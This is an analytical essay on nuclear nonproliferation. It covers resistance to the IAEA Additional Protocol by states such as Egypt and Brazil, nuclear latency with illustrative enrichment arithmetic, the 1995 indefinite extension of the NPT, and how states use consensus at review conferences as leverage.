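Under the comprehensive safeguards agreement that the treaty requires, inspectors check the nuclear material a state declares against its accounts. This should catch a government that takes uranium from a declared plant. It is much less useful against one that builds an undeclared plant, as Iraq did before the 1991 Gulf War. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research organisation in Washington, lists two more surprising events from the same decade that showed the need for better tools. South Africa revealed that it had secretly built and dismantled bombs, and North Korea failed to declare its nuclear work properly and then stopped cooperating.

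*Additional Protocol* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2021) describes the Protocol's aim as assurance about both declared activities and possible undeclared ones. Under the model text, a state must report things that ordinary safeguards barely cover, such as uranium mines, enrichment research that uses no nuclear material, and workshops that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to visit such places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces for traces of enriched uranium. The Protocol made a difference in South Korea, which disclosed laboratory enrichment experiments it had never reported when it prepared its first declaration in 2004.

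The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) told the IAEA's Board of Governors that 140 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force by June 2026. Guinea and Somalia were the latest. This count excludes the five nuclear-weapon states and India, whose protocols are attached to narrower agreements. The IAEA (2025) also gives a larger total that includes them, which was 144 protocols in mid-2025, 138 of them in states with comprehensive agreements.

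The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, in *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, counted 47 states that had an ordinary safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2024. Some of them have hardly anything to inspect. Others had signed a Protocol but not brought it into force, including Malaysia and Tunisia, which both signed in 2005 and had still not done so nearly twenty years later, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Egypt, Brazil, Argentina, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela had not signed one.

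States with little or no nuclear material can have a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual inspection rules. The IAEA's Board decided in 2005 that the original version was a weakness in the system. Fifteen states still had it at the end of 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, and the agency no longer draws any conclusion about them.

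States that accept the Protocol still have to wait for the IAEA's best finding, the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use and that nothing suggests any undeclared material or activity. The EU (2026) noted that the agency had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had both agreements. So for nearly half of the states that accepted the Protocol, the IAEA can't yet give the assurance that the Protocol was meant to make possible. Japan pointed out that the agency can't credibly give that assurance at all for states without a Protocol.

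### Egypt's refusal and Israel

Egypt cites Israel as its reason for refusing to sign the Additional Protocol. While Ahmed Aboul Gheit was foreign minister (2004 to 2011), his deputy read out a speech for him that rejected the Protocol as "a voluntary thing", according to Daily News Egypt's *Egypt refuses to sign additional UN nuclear protocols for stricter inspections*. The ministry added that Israel had not even signed the NPT. In a letter circulated by the IAEA (2003), Egypt had already complained that the world spent heavily on pursuing other suspected cases while Israel "escapes similar attention". In September 2025, Egypt was still asking every state in the Middle East to join the treaty and place all its nuclear plants under IAEA inspection, according to Ahram Online's *Egypt renews call for ME free of nuclear weapons* (2025).

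Egypt's complaint about Israel is fair, but it doesn't quite explain why Egypt refuses wider inspections, which would not make Israel's arsenal any more dangerous to it. Refusing helps Egypt only if it has something to hide, wants to keep the option of hiding something later, or wants other governments to notice and offer something in return. The last reason fits Egypt's other choices. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor also urges it to ratify the test-ban treaty and the treaty that makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, which Egypt signed in 1996. Egypt seems to be holding back several commitments until somebody does something about Israel.

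If Egypt is refusing to sign so that other governments will press Israel to join the treaty, the plan has not worked so far. Most of the governments that want Egypt to sign have little influence over Israel, and the United States, which has the most, has not used it to bring Israel into the treaty.

### Brazil's conditions

Brazil began attaching conditions before it joined the treaty. According to its *Defense White Paper*, the decree by which Congress approved the treaty in 1998 said that joining was "bound to the understanding" that effective measures would follow to end the arms race and eliminate nuclear weapons. The decree could not oblige other governments to disarm, but it gave Brazilian diplomats something to cite. Brazil told the 2010 review conference that the treaty was unfair but had in Article VI "the seed of its own self-correction".

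Brazil will accept safeguards beyond those the treaty requires only after the nuclear-weapon states have "advanced" in their own disarmament. This condition, which still matters, dates from December 2008, when President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva approved Brazil's *National Strategy of Defense* (2008). Brazil's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a report to that year's review conference, restates it.

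Brazil's strategy does not define an advance in disarmament by a number of warheads or a date. In 2010, two years after Brazil announced its condition, the United States and Russia signed a treaty cutting their deployed long-range warheads, but Brazil did not change its position. Brazil can easily maintain such a vague condition indefinitely, though it might answer that the nuclear-weapon states wrote Article VI in similarly vague terms.

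Brazil also has a good legal argument. Japan and the EU call the comprehensive agreement and the Protocol together "the current verification standard". Brazil (2026) replied at the latest review conference that the comprehensive agreement alone is the standard under Article III, and that the Protocol is voluntary and can't be a condition for using rights under the treaty. The final document of the 2010 conference, which all members accepted, supports Brazil's claim that the Protocol is voluntary. In a separate statement, Brazil (2026) called the Article IV right to peaceful nuclear energy "neither conditional nor derivative".

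The wording matters because exporters can refuse to sell to a state that falls below the "standard". In practice, Brazil has lost little by taking its position. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group made the Protocol a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology in 2011, it agreed to accept a regional inspection arrangement instead for the time being, and the obvious example was the one Brazil shares with Argentina.

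Under this arrangement, the two countries have inspected each other's plants since the early 1990s through a joint agency, ABACC, alongside the IAEA. In 2015 Brazil reported 25 facilities under inspection, including a uranium enrichment laboratory and a pilot plant on military sites, and about 60 inspections a year. This is far more openness than either country allowed in Carasales's day. But the record Brazil calls "impeccable" rests on the finding that no *declared* material has gone missing. It doesn't show whether there is undeclared material, which is the question the Protocol was written to settle.

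Brazil's objections to the Protocol also involve trade secrets and a submarine. Brazil developed its own enrichment technology, starting at a navy-linked centre in 1987, and claims the right to protect commercial information about it. The model Protocol lets a state arrange "managed access", in which inspectors see enough to do their job while the owner covers up what is commercially sensitive. Secrecy is therefore a stronger reason to negotiate how inspectors visit than to refuse the agreement outright.

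The submarine Brazil is building is a harder case. It will run on nuclear fuel and carry conventional weapons, which the NPT allows, but inspectors can't make routine visits to a reactor on patrol, so the fuel has to be exempt from the ordinary inspection rules for a time. Since 2022 Brazil has been negotiating "special procedures" with the IAEA and ABACC to show that none of the fuel is diverted. *Durable institution under fire?*, an article on whether the treaty can survive a world with several great powers, treats possible exemptions for such submarines as a test of the treaty's flexibility and doubts that all the great powers will accept them.

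### Nuclear latency

A member can also limit its commitment by developing nuclear latency, the ability to make a weapon quickly without having made one. The treaty does little to prevent this. Article II forbids making nuclear weapons but not enriched uranium or plutonium, and Article IV protects peaceful nuclear work in general terms.

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors mostly use fuel of up to 5 per cent, and bombs about 90 per cent. Most of the work of reaching 90 per cent is done by the time uranium reaches 5 per cent, because enrichment mainly consists of removing uranium-238, and nearly all of that is removed early.

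Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. Uranium with a fraction x of uranium-235 has the value

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)),

and the work needed is the value of the product plus the value of the waste, minus the value of what went in. Suppose the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. Making 1 kg of weapons-grade uranium then takes 218.2 kg of natural uranium and leaves 217.2 kg of waste, so the work is

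1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869 ≈ 193 units.

Stopping at 5 per cent on the way there uses up 137 of the 193.

| Uranium-235 content | Typical use | Uranium still in process per kg of weapons-grade | Share of the work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 218 kg | 0% |
| 5% | Power reactor fuel | 19 kg | 71% |
| 20% | Some research reactors | 4.6 kg | 90% |
| 90% | Weapons | 1 kg | 100% |

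The IAEA estimates that 25 kg of uranium-235 is roughly enough for a bomb, and producing it takes about 5,400 units of enrichment work. A large power reactor needs around 100,000 units a year, so a plant built to supply one reactor could be rearranged to make material for about eighteen bombs a year. The same arithmetic applies to low-enriched uranium (below 20 per cent uranium-235), which Brazil plans to use in its submarine.

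Reprocessing is the other route to bomb material. Spent reactor fuel contains plutonium mixed with highly radioactive waste, and a reprocessing plant separates the plutonium chemically so that it can go into new fuel. Once the plutonium is separated, making bomb components from it takes relatively little time. For planning, the IAEA assumes one to three weeks when starting from pure plutonium compounds, compared with three to twelve months when starting from low-enriched uranium.

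Japan has both enrichment and reprocessing technology, and more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home, enough for about a thousand bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kg each. All of this is lawful. Japan has had the Additional Protocol in force since 1999, and every year since 2004 the IAEA has drawn the "broader conclusion" that all of the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. Japan also runs a laboratory jointly with the IAEA inside its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. The Japanese mission in Vienna calls the country a "model state" for safeguards, and this seems deserved.

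A state can accept every available inspection and still be close to a bomb. Inspectors at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant could report missing plutonium but could not recover it, and their report would do little to deter a government that had decided to build weapons openly. Nixon relied on the same kind of uncertainty about whether Japan would build weapons when he advised it in 1972 to take its time over ratifying and keep China concerned. Japan may not intend its plutonium to create this uncertainty, but its neighbours can see how close it brings Japan to a bomb.

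Latency shortens only part of the process of building a nuclear arsenal, though. Dalton (2026) writes in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* that a state with bomb fuel still needs a tested warhead design, missiles or aircraft that can reach the enemy, and trained units. Dalton thinks a new nuclear state would stay exposed to attack or sabotage until it had perhaps a hundred weapons that could survive a first strike. Still, the fuel is the part that inspectors can monitor most easily, so a government that already has it gives others far less warning when it does the rest.

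### Allies and Saudi Arabia

For decades, worries about new nuclear states centred on enemies of the United States. Dalton, who works on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, finds that many of the most likely candidates are now under American protection. Dalton names Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine, which has American support but no formal guarantee, as friendly countries with at least some public debate about getting nuclear weapons. Their regions have become more dangerous, and under President Donald Trump many no longer trust America's promise to protect them. Dalton suggests that some may wait for the 2028 presidential election before deciding.

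According to the IAEA's list, the six governments most openly discussed as future nuclear states all have the Additional Protocol in force, and none of them is refusing inspections.

South Korea has the most developed debate about having nuclear weapons. Polls regularly find that about seven in ten South Koreans are in favour, although the foreign minister has argued firmly against leaving the treaty. South Korea's nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States prevents it from enriching uranium or reprocessing American-supplied fuel without American consent. In a joint fact sheet published in November 2025, the United States backed a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. If that goes ahead, South Korea will come closer to Japan's position without leaving or breaking the treaty.

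The dangers Dalton describes help explain why an ally might settle for enriching reactor fuel. A state that openly sought a bomb would risk sanctions, sabotage and the loss of its alliance. China has already frozen tourism to South Korea and cut off critical minerals to Japan over matters that, in Dalton's view, hurt it much less than a Korean or Japanese bomb would. Enrichment for reactor fuel carries some of the same risks, but a government can defend it by citing Article IV.

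Saudi Arabia wants enrichment too, and has been less careful about what it says. In January 2025 its energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, announced that the kingdom would enrich uranium and sell it. Its neighbour the United Arab Emirates promised the United States in 2009 that it would neither enrich nor reprocess, and it has the Protocol in force. Saudi Arabia has resisted making the same promise. It gave up its small quantities protocol in 2024, which means more inspection, but a state has to give one up anyway before it brings fuel to its first reactor.

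In 2018 Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, told CBS that his country did not want a bomb, but that if Iran developed one, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". Article II has no exception for a neighbour's actions. The remark may have been meant mainly for Washington, but taken at face value it describes a state that complies with the treaty without being committed to it, because it would stop complying if Iran got a bomb.

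### Weak commitment or bargaining?

Syria is the best evidence that a state that refuses inspections may be hiding nuclear work. It never accepted the Protocol, and under Bashar al-Assad it secretly built a reactor at Dair Alzour, which Israel bombed in 2007. The IAEA was still trying to resolve questions about the reactor when Assad fell. Davenport (2026) reports in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* that in August 2026 the new government showed inspectors several tons of nuclear material that Assad's government had never declared. Libya also worked secretly on a bomb while it had no Protocol.

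Some governments have also used the Protocol to prove that they have changed. Libya signed in March 2004, within months of giving up its weapons programme, and Iraq brought its Protocol into force in 2012. In *Syria* (2026), Farrey, speaking for the United Kingdom, asked the new Syrian government to do the same.

Refusing the Additional Protocol is much more common than cheating. Dozens of states have no Protocol in force, but few of them are known to have had secret weapons programmes. Brazil and Argentina have gone without it for more than 25 years, and inspectors have found no diversion in either. Refusal alone is therefore weak evidence of a government's intentions. It is stronger evidence when the state also has a dangerous rival or wants an enrichment plant it has no obvious need for. Saudi Arabia has such a rival and wants such a plant. Brazil has the technology but no such rival,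 while Egypt has a rival but no enrichment plant.

The other reading, that refusers want a better deal and do not want weapons, fits Brazil best. Its constitution forbids non-peaceful nuclear activity, and it has said publicly what it wants in return. South Africa makes this reading harder to accept as a general rule, because it shows that a state can press for disarmament without holding back on inspections. It also criticises the nuclear-weapon states, yet it signed the Protocol in 2002 and, according to Hiroshima for Peace, favours universal adoption as long as it stays voluntary.

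A state that is bargaining should also reduce its demands or settle eventually, and neither Brazil nor Egypt has. Their demands are so large, and so far beyond what most of the governments asking them to sign could deliver, that the result is the same as a plain refusal. They may not mind, since Brazil loses little by holding out while exporters accept its regional arrangement, and Egypt's domestic and Arab audiences would dislike a concession while Israel makes none.

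Brazil doesn't want nuclear weapons today, but a future government might, and the country's plants would be just as useful to that government. The Protocol would give other countries a better chance of noticing such a change. That is a good reason to ask Brazil to sign, and it doesn't depend on distrusting anyone now in office.

In September 2026, the IAEA's Board took Syria off its regular agenda. Egypt and Saudi Arabia, neither of which had a Protocol of its own in force, were among the four countries that drafted the resolution recognising Syria's progress.

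## How a 25-year time limit was traded for promises in 1995

Egypt now refuses the Additional Protocol in protest at Israel's place outside the NPT. In 1995 it could withhold something more valuable, its agreement to make the treaty permanent. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. The nuclear-weapon states wanted a permanent treaty, and in May 1995 the members agreed in return for promises on disarmament, treaty reviews and the Middle East. The nuclear-weapon states have kept few of those promises in full.

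### Who had wanted a time limit

Under Article X.2, a conference had to meet twenty-five years after the treaty took effect and decide whether the treaty would "continue in force indefinitely" or be extended for "an additional fixed period or periods". The decision needed a majority of all members, not just of those attending.

The superpowers' drafts of 1965 and 1967 had no end date, though any member could withdraw on three months' notice if its supreme interests were at stake. In a 1989 article, *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*, Graham traces the objections to an unlimited term back to Italy, West Germany and Switzerland. The Italian delegate said that a treaty without limit would put future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-First Meeting*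 (1967). Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew itself for every state that did not give notice to leave. The Swiss argued that states without nuclear weapons could not bind themselves indefinitely if the nuclear powers failed to achieve results on disarmament.

Disarmament was only one motive for the time limit. Bunn (1994), an American lawyer who worked on the treaty, explains that Germany and Italy relied on their alliance with the United States instead of building their own bomb, and that the alliance was not guaranteed to last. The Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), by a British disarmament research group, adds Sweden and says that these countries wanted to be able to build weapons if the treaty failed. The clause that critics of the nuclear powers later valued therefore began partly as a way for rich industrial states to keep the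 option of building a bomb. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* reports that Australia's prime minister thought even twenty-five years was too long in 1968.

Washington and Moscow took successive periods from Italy's proposal but dropped the easy exit, and Article X.2 appeared in their draft of January 1968. At the time, Egypt favoured a treaty of unlimited duration, and it told the negotiators that it would accept the new clause only if the clause could not be used to end the treaty after twenty-five years.

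By 1995 Italy, Germany and Sweden backed a permanent treaty, and most of the states that wanted a limit were developing countries. Bunn thought the vote gave these countries "real bargaining leverage" for the first time since they had joined. They could ask for an end to nuclear testing and the production of bomb material, deeper cuts in arsenals, and firmer security assurances, and vote no if these demands were not met.

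The strength of this threat depended on what would happen if the conference agreed on nothing. India and Nigeria spoke of the treaty as expiring in 1995. Graham replied that it would continue until a majority decided otherwise, since Article X.2 did not list termination as an option. This reading was convenient for Graham, who was then general counsel of the US arms control agency and later led the American delegation to the conference, but the negotiating history supports it fairly well. If Graham was right, states could not end the treaty by blocking a decision and would have needed a majority for a short extension.

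### The options and the lobbying

The members debated several versions of the future, which differed mainly in what would have to happen for the treaty to end.

| Option | What would end the treaty | Who favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | Nothing in Article X.2 | The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Canada and their supporters |
| Indefinite extension with recommendations on disarmament | Nothing in Article X.2 | Mexico |
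| 25-year periods that renew automatically | A majority vote to stop | Indonesia, Malaysia and other Non-Aligned states |
| Successive periods, each needing a vote | No majority for renewal | South African diplomats, early in 1995 |
| One fixed period | The end date | An adviser to South Africa's foreign minister |

Some Non-Aligned states had also suggested an extension of about two years, to force the nuclear powers to finish a test ban. Bunn warned that this could end the treaty by accident. Article X.2 provides for only one extension conference, so a second one in 1997 might have had no legal power to extend the treaty again.

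Four of the five nuclear-weapon states, all except China, had made unconditional indefinite extension a major foreign policy aim. They and their allies collected pledges through NATO, the European Union and other bodies, and sent ambassadors and trade officials around the world. The Acronym Institute reports that some governments spoke of aid and trade sweeteners, or of threats. Mexico was in a currency crisis and needed American help, and its experienced ambassador, Miguel Marin Bosch, stayed at the conference but had little freedom to act. Venezuela's ambassador resigned in the final week, when his government agreed to support indefinite extension.

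This pressure explains a long quarrel over whether to vote by secret ballot. Most Non-Aligned states wanted secrecy, to protect small governments from retaliation. Al Gore, the US vice president, told the conference that a secret ballot would undermine "the democratic spirit". Open voting is normal at the UN, and governments usually answer for their votes. But the Western states also refused to let the conference vote on the type of ballot, which suggests they doubted they had enough votes to win.

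The nuclear-weapon states made concessions too, most of them in the two weeks before the conference opened on 17 April. Britain announced that it would retire its free-fall nuclear bombs by the end of 1998. Britain and France dropped their demand that a test ban allow "safety tests". All five supported the new Security Council Resolution 984 on security assurances.

No one knows whether indefinite extension would have won a vote. The treaty had 178 members, so a majority was 90. Canada submitted its proposal for indefinite extension on behalf of 103 states, and eight more joined later. But du Preez (2026), in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, doubts that all of them would have voted for it. Du Preez, a South African delegate at the time, recalls Non-Aligned diplomats admitting that they had signed without instructions from home. Two advocacy groups that studied the delegations'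 speeches counted only 63 to 73 states in favour of unconditional extension, and about 92 undecided or in favour of something else. Both counts could be right if many governments signed Canada's proposal but preferred another outcome, and in that case the result could have depended on whether the ballot was secret.

### South Africa's proposal

South Africa had dismantled its bombs, joined the treaty in 1991 and joined the Non-Aligned Movement in 1994, so it had standing with both camps. In January 1995 its diplomat Peter Goosen presented a legal opinion that included the option of extending the treaty for successive periods, each needing a positive vote. Many delegates thought this was South Africa's position, although the government had not yet chosen one.

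South Africa chose its position on 1 and 2 April, when Deputy President Thabo Mbeki met Foreign Minister Alfred Nzo and senior officials in Pretoria. Nzo preferred a limited extension. Mbeki surprised the diplomats by insisting on an indefinite one, accompanied by a set of principles that would have moral weight without putting the treaty's existence at risk. Goosen and du Preez drafted the principles overnight.

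The role of American pressure is disputed. President Bill Clinton and Colin Powell, who had recently retired as the top US military officer, both wrote to President Nelson Mandela in February. Du Preez says the letters prompted the Pretoria meeting but had no direct influence on the decision, and finds no evidence that Washington swayed Mbeki. The Acronym Institute gives more weight to high-level talks with the United States and Canada, and to the failure of the other Non-Aligned leaders to unite behind an alternative.

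Halfway through the conference, foreign ministers of the Non-Aligned Movement met at Bandung in Indonesia from 25 to 27 April to agree on a 25-year rolling extension. They failed again because African states led by Benin blocked it. Indonesia then put its effort into strengthening the promises.

Meanwhile the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, had found that a majority favoured indefinite extension, but most of them also wanted much more. He gathered about 25 delegations in private and had them negotiate from a South African draft, which went through eleven versions. He later told Welsh (1995) that the South African proposal was the second most important factor in the outcome, after the members' shared wish to extend the treaty in some form.

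### The package of 11 May 1995

On 11 May Dhanapala told the conference that a majority for indefinite extension clearly existed, so that no vote was necessary, and heard no objection. The members thereby adopted three linked decisions: the extension, a stronger review process with preparatory meetings in most years, and a set of "principles and objectives". In the principles they agreed to

- complete a comprehensive test ban treaty by the end of 1996, with the nuclear-weapon states exercising "utmost restraint" on testing until it took effect;
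- negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons;
- make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons, with elimination as the ultimate goal;
- consider further security assurances, possibly in a binding treaty;
- require buyers of nuclear material to renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspection of all their nuclear plants before any new supply deal.

The Arab states had withheld support until the conference dealt with Israel. Fourteen of them drafted a resolution, and the United States, Russia and Britain sponsored a milder version that did not name Israel. The final version, the NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Resolution on the Middle East* (1995), endorsed efforts towards a regional zone free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The conference adopted it minutes after the other three texts.

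Deciding without a vote let governments describe the result differently. The NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) shows that Malaysia's delegate denied there was any consensus and called the extension "a carte blanche to the nuclear-weapon States". Nigeria and Egypt said they could not support it. Iran's delegate called it a "conditional indefinite extension", because without the other decisions the members would have had to vote. Graham told reporters that the extension was legally binding, that the principles and the review process were only politically binding, and that the package was deliberately not conditional.

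Iran was right about how the members reached the deal. Graham was also right that if someone broke it, the members could complain but could not take back the extension.

### What became of the promises

China tested a nuclear weapon four days after the extension. According to the Acronym Institute, diplomats had tried to persuade the Chinese military to wait until the conference ended. In June, France announced a new series of tests. In the United States, the Pentagon reportedly had permission to argue for allowing small tests under the future test ban treaty, as long as it waited until the extension was secure. The vote influenced these governments, but perhaps affected their timing more than their plans.

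Negotiators completed the test ban treaty in 1996, as the principles required, and France ended its tests early that year. The treaty was the clearest success of the package, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never taken effect. The 1995 package set no deadline for a ban on producing fissile material, and governments have still not negotiated the ban. The rule on new supply deals lasted until 2008, when exporters made their exception for India.

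In 2000 the New Agenda Coalition, a group of seven non-nuclear states that included South Africa, Egypt, Brazil and Mexico, negotiated a more detailed list, the "13 steps", with the nuclear-weapon states. The list included an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals, which was stronger than the "ultimate goal" of 1995. The members also called for a fissile material treaty within five years. Another step was to preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Russian missile defences, and to bring the START II arms reduction treaty into force. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Russia abandoned START II a day later.

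The 2010 conference produced an action plan of 64 points, of which 22 concerned disarmament. One of the few disarmament points with a date asked the nuclear-weapon states to report in 2014 on their progress. All five did, but some disclosed much more about their arsenals than others. In May 2026 the members were still trying to reaffirm the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010, but according to the Arms Control Association they could not agree on a text.

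Governments kept the dated promises better than the undated ones. This is weak evidence that deadlines help, because governments may set dates only for what they already expect to do.

### The Middle East zone

The zone did not fit this pattern because it depended on Israel, which had not joined the treaty and was not bound by the 1995 resolution. Israel held that regional peace had to come first, whereas Egypt argued that a nuclear-armed Israel was an obstacle to peace.

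Hardly anything happened for fifteen years. In 2010 the Arab states insisted on progress on the zone as a condition of a successful conference, and the members agreed that the UN secretary-general and the resolution's three sponsors would convene a regional conference in 2012. The NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (2010) also declared that the 1995 resolution "remains valid until the goals and objectives are achieved".

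Finland agreed to host the conference, and the Finnish diplomat Jaakko Laajava spent a year trying to arrange it. In November 2012 the United States announced that the conference could not take place, citing conditions in the region and the lack of agreement on terms. Israel had not agreed to attend.

On 29 April 2013 Egypt's delegation walked out of a preparatory meeting in Geneva and stayed away for the rest of the session, but Egypt did not leave the treaty. The protest did Egypt little harm and may have had some effect. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The NPT Turns 45* (2013) reports that in June a US official, Thomas Countryman, named the proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction as one of two issues that had played a major role in the preparations for the 2015 review conference. From October, Israeli and Arab diplomats met several times in Switzerland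 but could not agree on an agenda, because Israel wanted to discuss regional security in general and the Arab states wanted to focus on the weapons.

At the 2015 review conference, Egypt and its allies asked for a firm date. The final draft called for the UN secretary-general to convene the zone conference by 1 March 2016, without the three sponsors as joint conveners. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected the draft, and the United States objected to what it considered an arbitrary deadline. Because the review conference worked by consensus, this blocked the whole document. The official conclusion, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Previous Conferences* (2026), records only that members could not agree "despite intensive consultations".

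Both sides had a reasonable argument. The Arab states had accepted a permanent treaty partly in return for the resolution, and twenty years later they had not even had a meeting. But a conference without Israel could not create the zone, as has become clear from the yearly conferences the UN General Assembly has convened since 2019, which Israel and the United States have not attended.

### Was it a bad trade?

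Critics say the non-nuclear states gave up a permanent source of pressure for promises they cannot enforce. Nigeria's delegate predicted in 1995 that indefinite extension would remove the urgency from disarmament talks, and there has been considerable evidence since then that he was right.

Defenders of the indefinite extension reply that a treaty with an end date would have encouraged hedging. If a state believes the ban on nuclear weapons may lapse, it has reason to prepare for that, and so do its rivals. If a weapons programme takes ten years, a treaty due to end in 2020 gives a nervous government reason to start by 2010, and a two-year extension gives it reason to start at once. Graham made this point in 1989, and Bunn, who was much more sympathetic to the non-nuclear states, agreed that a short extension could defeat the treaty's purpose.

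Du Preez adds that if the treaty had needed renewal after twenty-five years, the decision would have fallen to the 2020 conference, which the pandemic delayed until 2022. That conference met during Russia's invasion of Ukraine and could not agree on a final document. Renewal might have been impossible, although it would have needed only a majority, not consensus.

This argument is strong against a single fixed period, and against successive periods that each need a positive vote. It is much weaker against periods that renew automatically, which Indonesia's group proposed and Bunn had suggested as a compromise, because a deadlock in 2022 would then have left the treaty in force. Malaysia's delegate said that automatic renewal would "in effect" have been an indefinite extension, with a legal basis for holding the nuclear-weapon states to account.

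But the automatic version would also have given the non-nuclear states weaker leverage. To use it, a majority of members would have had to vote to end a treaty that most of them relied on for protection against their neighbours, and the nuclear-weapon states would have known this. The Acronym Institute writes that the non-nuclear states "simultaneously wanted and feared" the power to bring the treaty down.

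A threat that is unlikely to be carried out can still win concessions, as it did in April 1995, though they were modest. With 25-year periods, the non-nuclear states would have had one vote around 2020 and the next around 2045. It is hard to believe that such distant votes would have changed the Senate's mind about the test ban or kept the United States in the missile defence treaty. The non-nuclear states probably gave up less than their critics think, although they might have asked for more deadlines in return.

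## How review conferences are used as leverage

The NPT was extended indefinitely in 1995, so its members no longer vote on whether it continues. Dissatisfied members can still press their demands at the review conference, which lasts about four weeks and takes place roughly every five years. By custom, members adopt its outcome document by consensus, so one state can block it. Six of the eleven conferences since 1975 have ended without an agreed document, including the last three. Any member can object, but this power is most useful to states that want few written commitments, and on disarmament those are the nuclear-weapon states.

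### From preparatory meetings to a final text

A preparatory committee meets once a year in the three years before each conference. MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* explains that it settles the agenda, chooses officers and holds early discussions. In 2000 the members agreed that the third of these meetings should try to recommend a text to the conference. Arms Control Association's *Waiting for Godot at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* reports that no third meeting has ever managed to do so. Delegates from 145 states tried again in 2025, but a quarrel over how to strengthen the review process stopped work on the recommendations.

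The conference therefore starts more or less from nothing. Three main committees divide the treaty. One covers disarmament and security assurances, another covers safeguards and nuclear-weapon-free zones, and the third covers peaceful nuclear energy. Each can set up a smaller body for a difficult subject. The president, who has always come from a non-nuclear-weapon state, tries to combine the results into one document, which can be very long. The 2022 draft had 187 paragraphs reviewing the past and 102 about the future, according to Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Clock Ticks Down*.

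The rules do not require consensus. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the draft rules for the latest conference, under which members should make "every effort" to agree on matters of substance. If a matter comes to a vote, the president must wait 48 hours and keep looking for agreement. After that, two-thirds of the states voting can decide, provided they are also a majority of the states taking part. With 130 states present, as in 2026, 87 votes would always have been enough.

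No review conference has adopted a final document by vote, probably because much of any such document concerns what the nuclear-weapon states should do. The other members could easily outvote those five governments but could not make them carry out a promise they had voted against.

### What blocking gains and what it risks

A state that could block consensus gains most before the last day of the conference. A president who expects the state to object to a paragraph has good reason to soften or drop that paragraph, so the state may get what it wants without blocking anything. It avoids criticism in a text that every member has endorsed, and new promises that others could quote later. The 2010 document, for example, still helps Brazil resist the Additional Protocol.

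A state can also withhold agreement until it gets something, as the Arab states did in 1995 and 2010 over a Middle East zone. But the threat is believable only if the state would rather have no document than the one on offer. The bargaining therefore tends to favour whichever side needs a document less, such as a nuclear-weapon state that wants no new disarmament commitments when it faces a non-nuclear state that came to get them. In 1995 the nuclear-weapon states badly wanted the treaty extended, and the non-nuclear states have had nothing as valuable to withhold since.

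The main risk for a state that blocks the final text is blame. On the last day the president can formally put the text forward, and any state that objects must then do so publicly. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an eyewitness account of that year's final day, calls this one of the president's most formidable levers. The blocking state also loses any paragraphs it liked. But it faces no formal penalty, and a government already under sanctions for fighting a war may not much mind more criticism.

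Blocking an outcome document does not change anyone's legal duties, which come from the treaty's articles and which members can change only by amendment. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, made this point after the 2026 conference. Iran is still barred from building a bomb, and the United States must still negotiate on disarmament. Members lose an agreed judgment of how well everyone is meeting these duties, along with any new political promises.

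### Eleven conferences

| Year | Agreed final document? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | The president wrote most of a short declaration, and members attached reservations |
| 1980 | No | Members disagreed over disarmament, including a nuclear test ban |
| 1985 | Yes | The text recorded open disagreement over a test ban |
| 1990 | No | Members disagreed over a test ban |
| 1995 | No, but a package of decisions | Members made the treaty permanent without a vote |
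| 2000 | Yes | Members agreed on both a review of the past and the "13 steps" on disarmament |
| 2005 | No | A dispute over the agenda used up much of the time |
| 2010 | Yes | Members agreed on a 64-point plan, but the review of the past was the president's own |
| 2015 | No | The United States, Britain and Canada rejected a date for a Middle East conference |
| 2022 | No | Russia objected to passages connected with its war in Ukraine |
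| 2026 | No | The United States and Iran disagreed over a paragraph about Iran |

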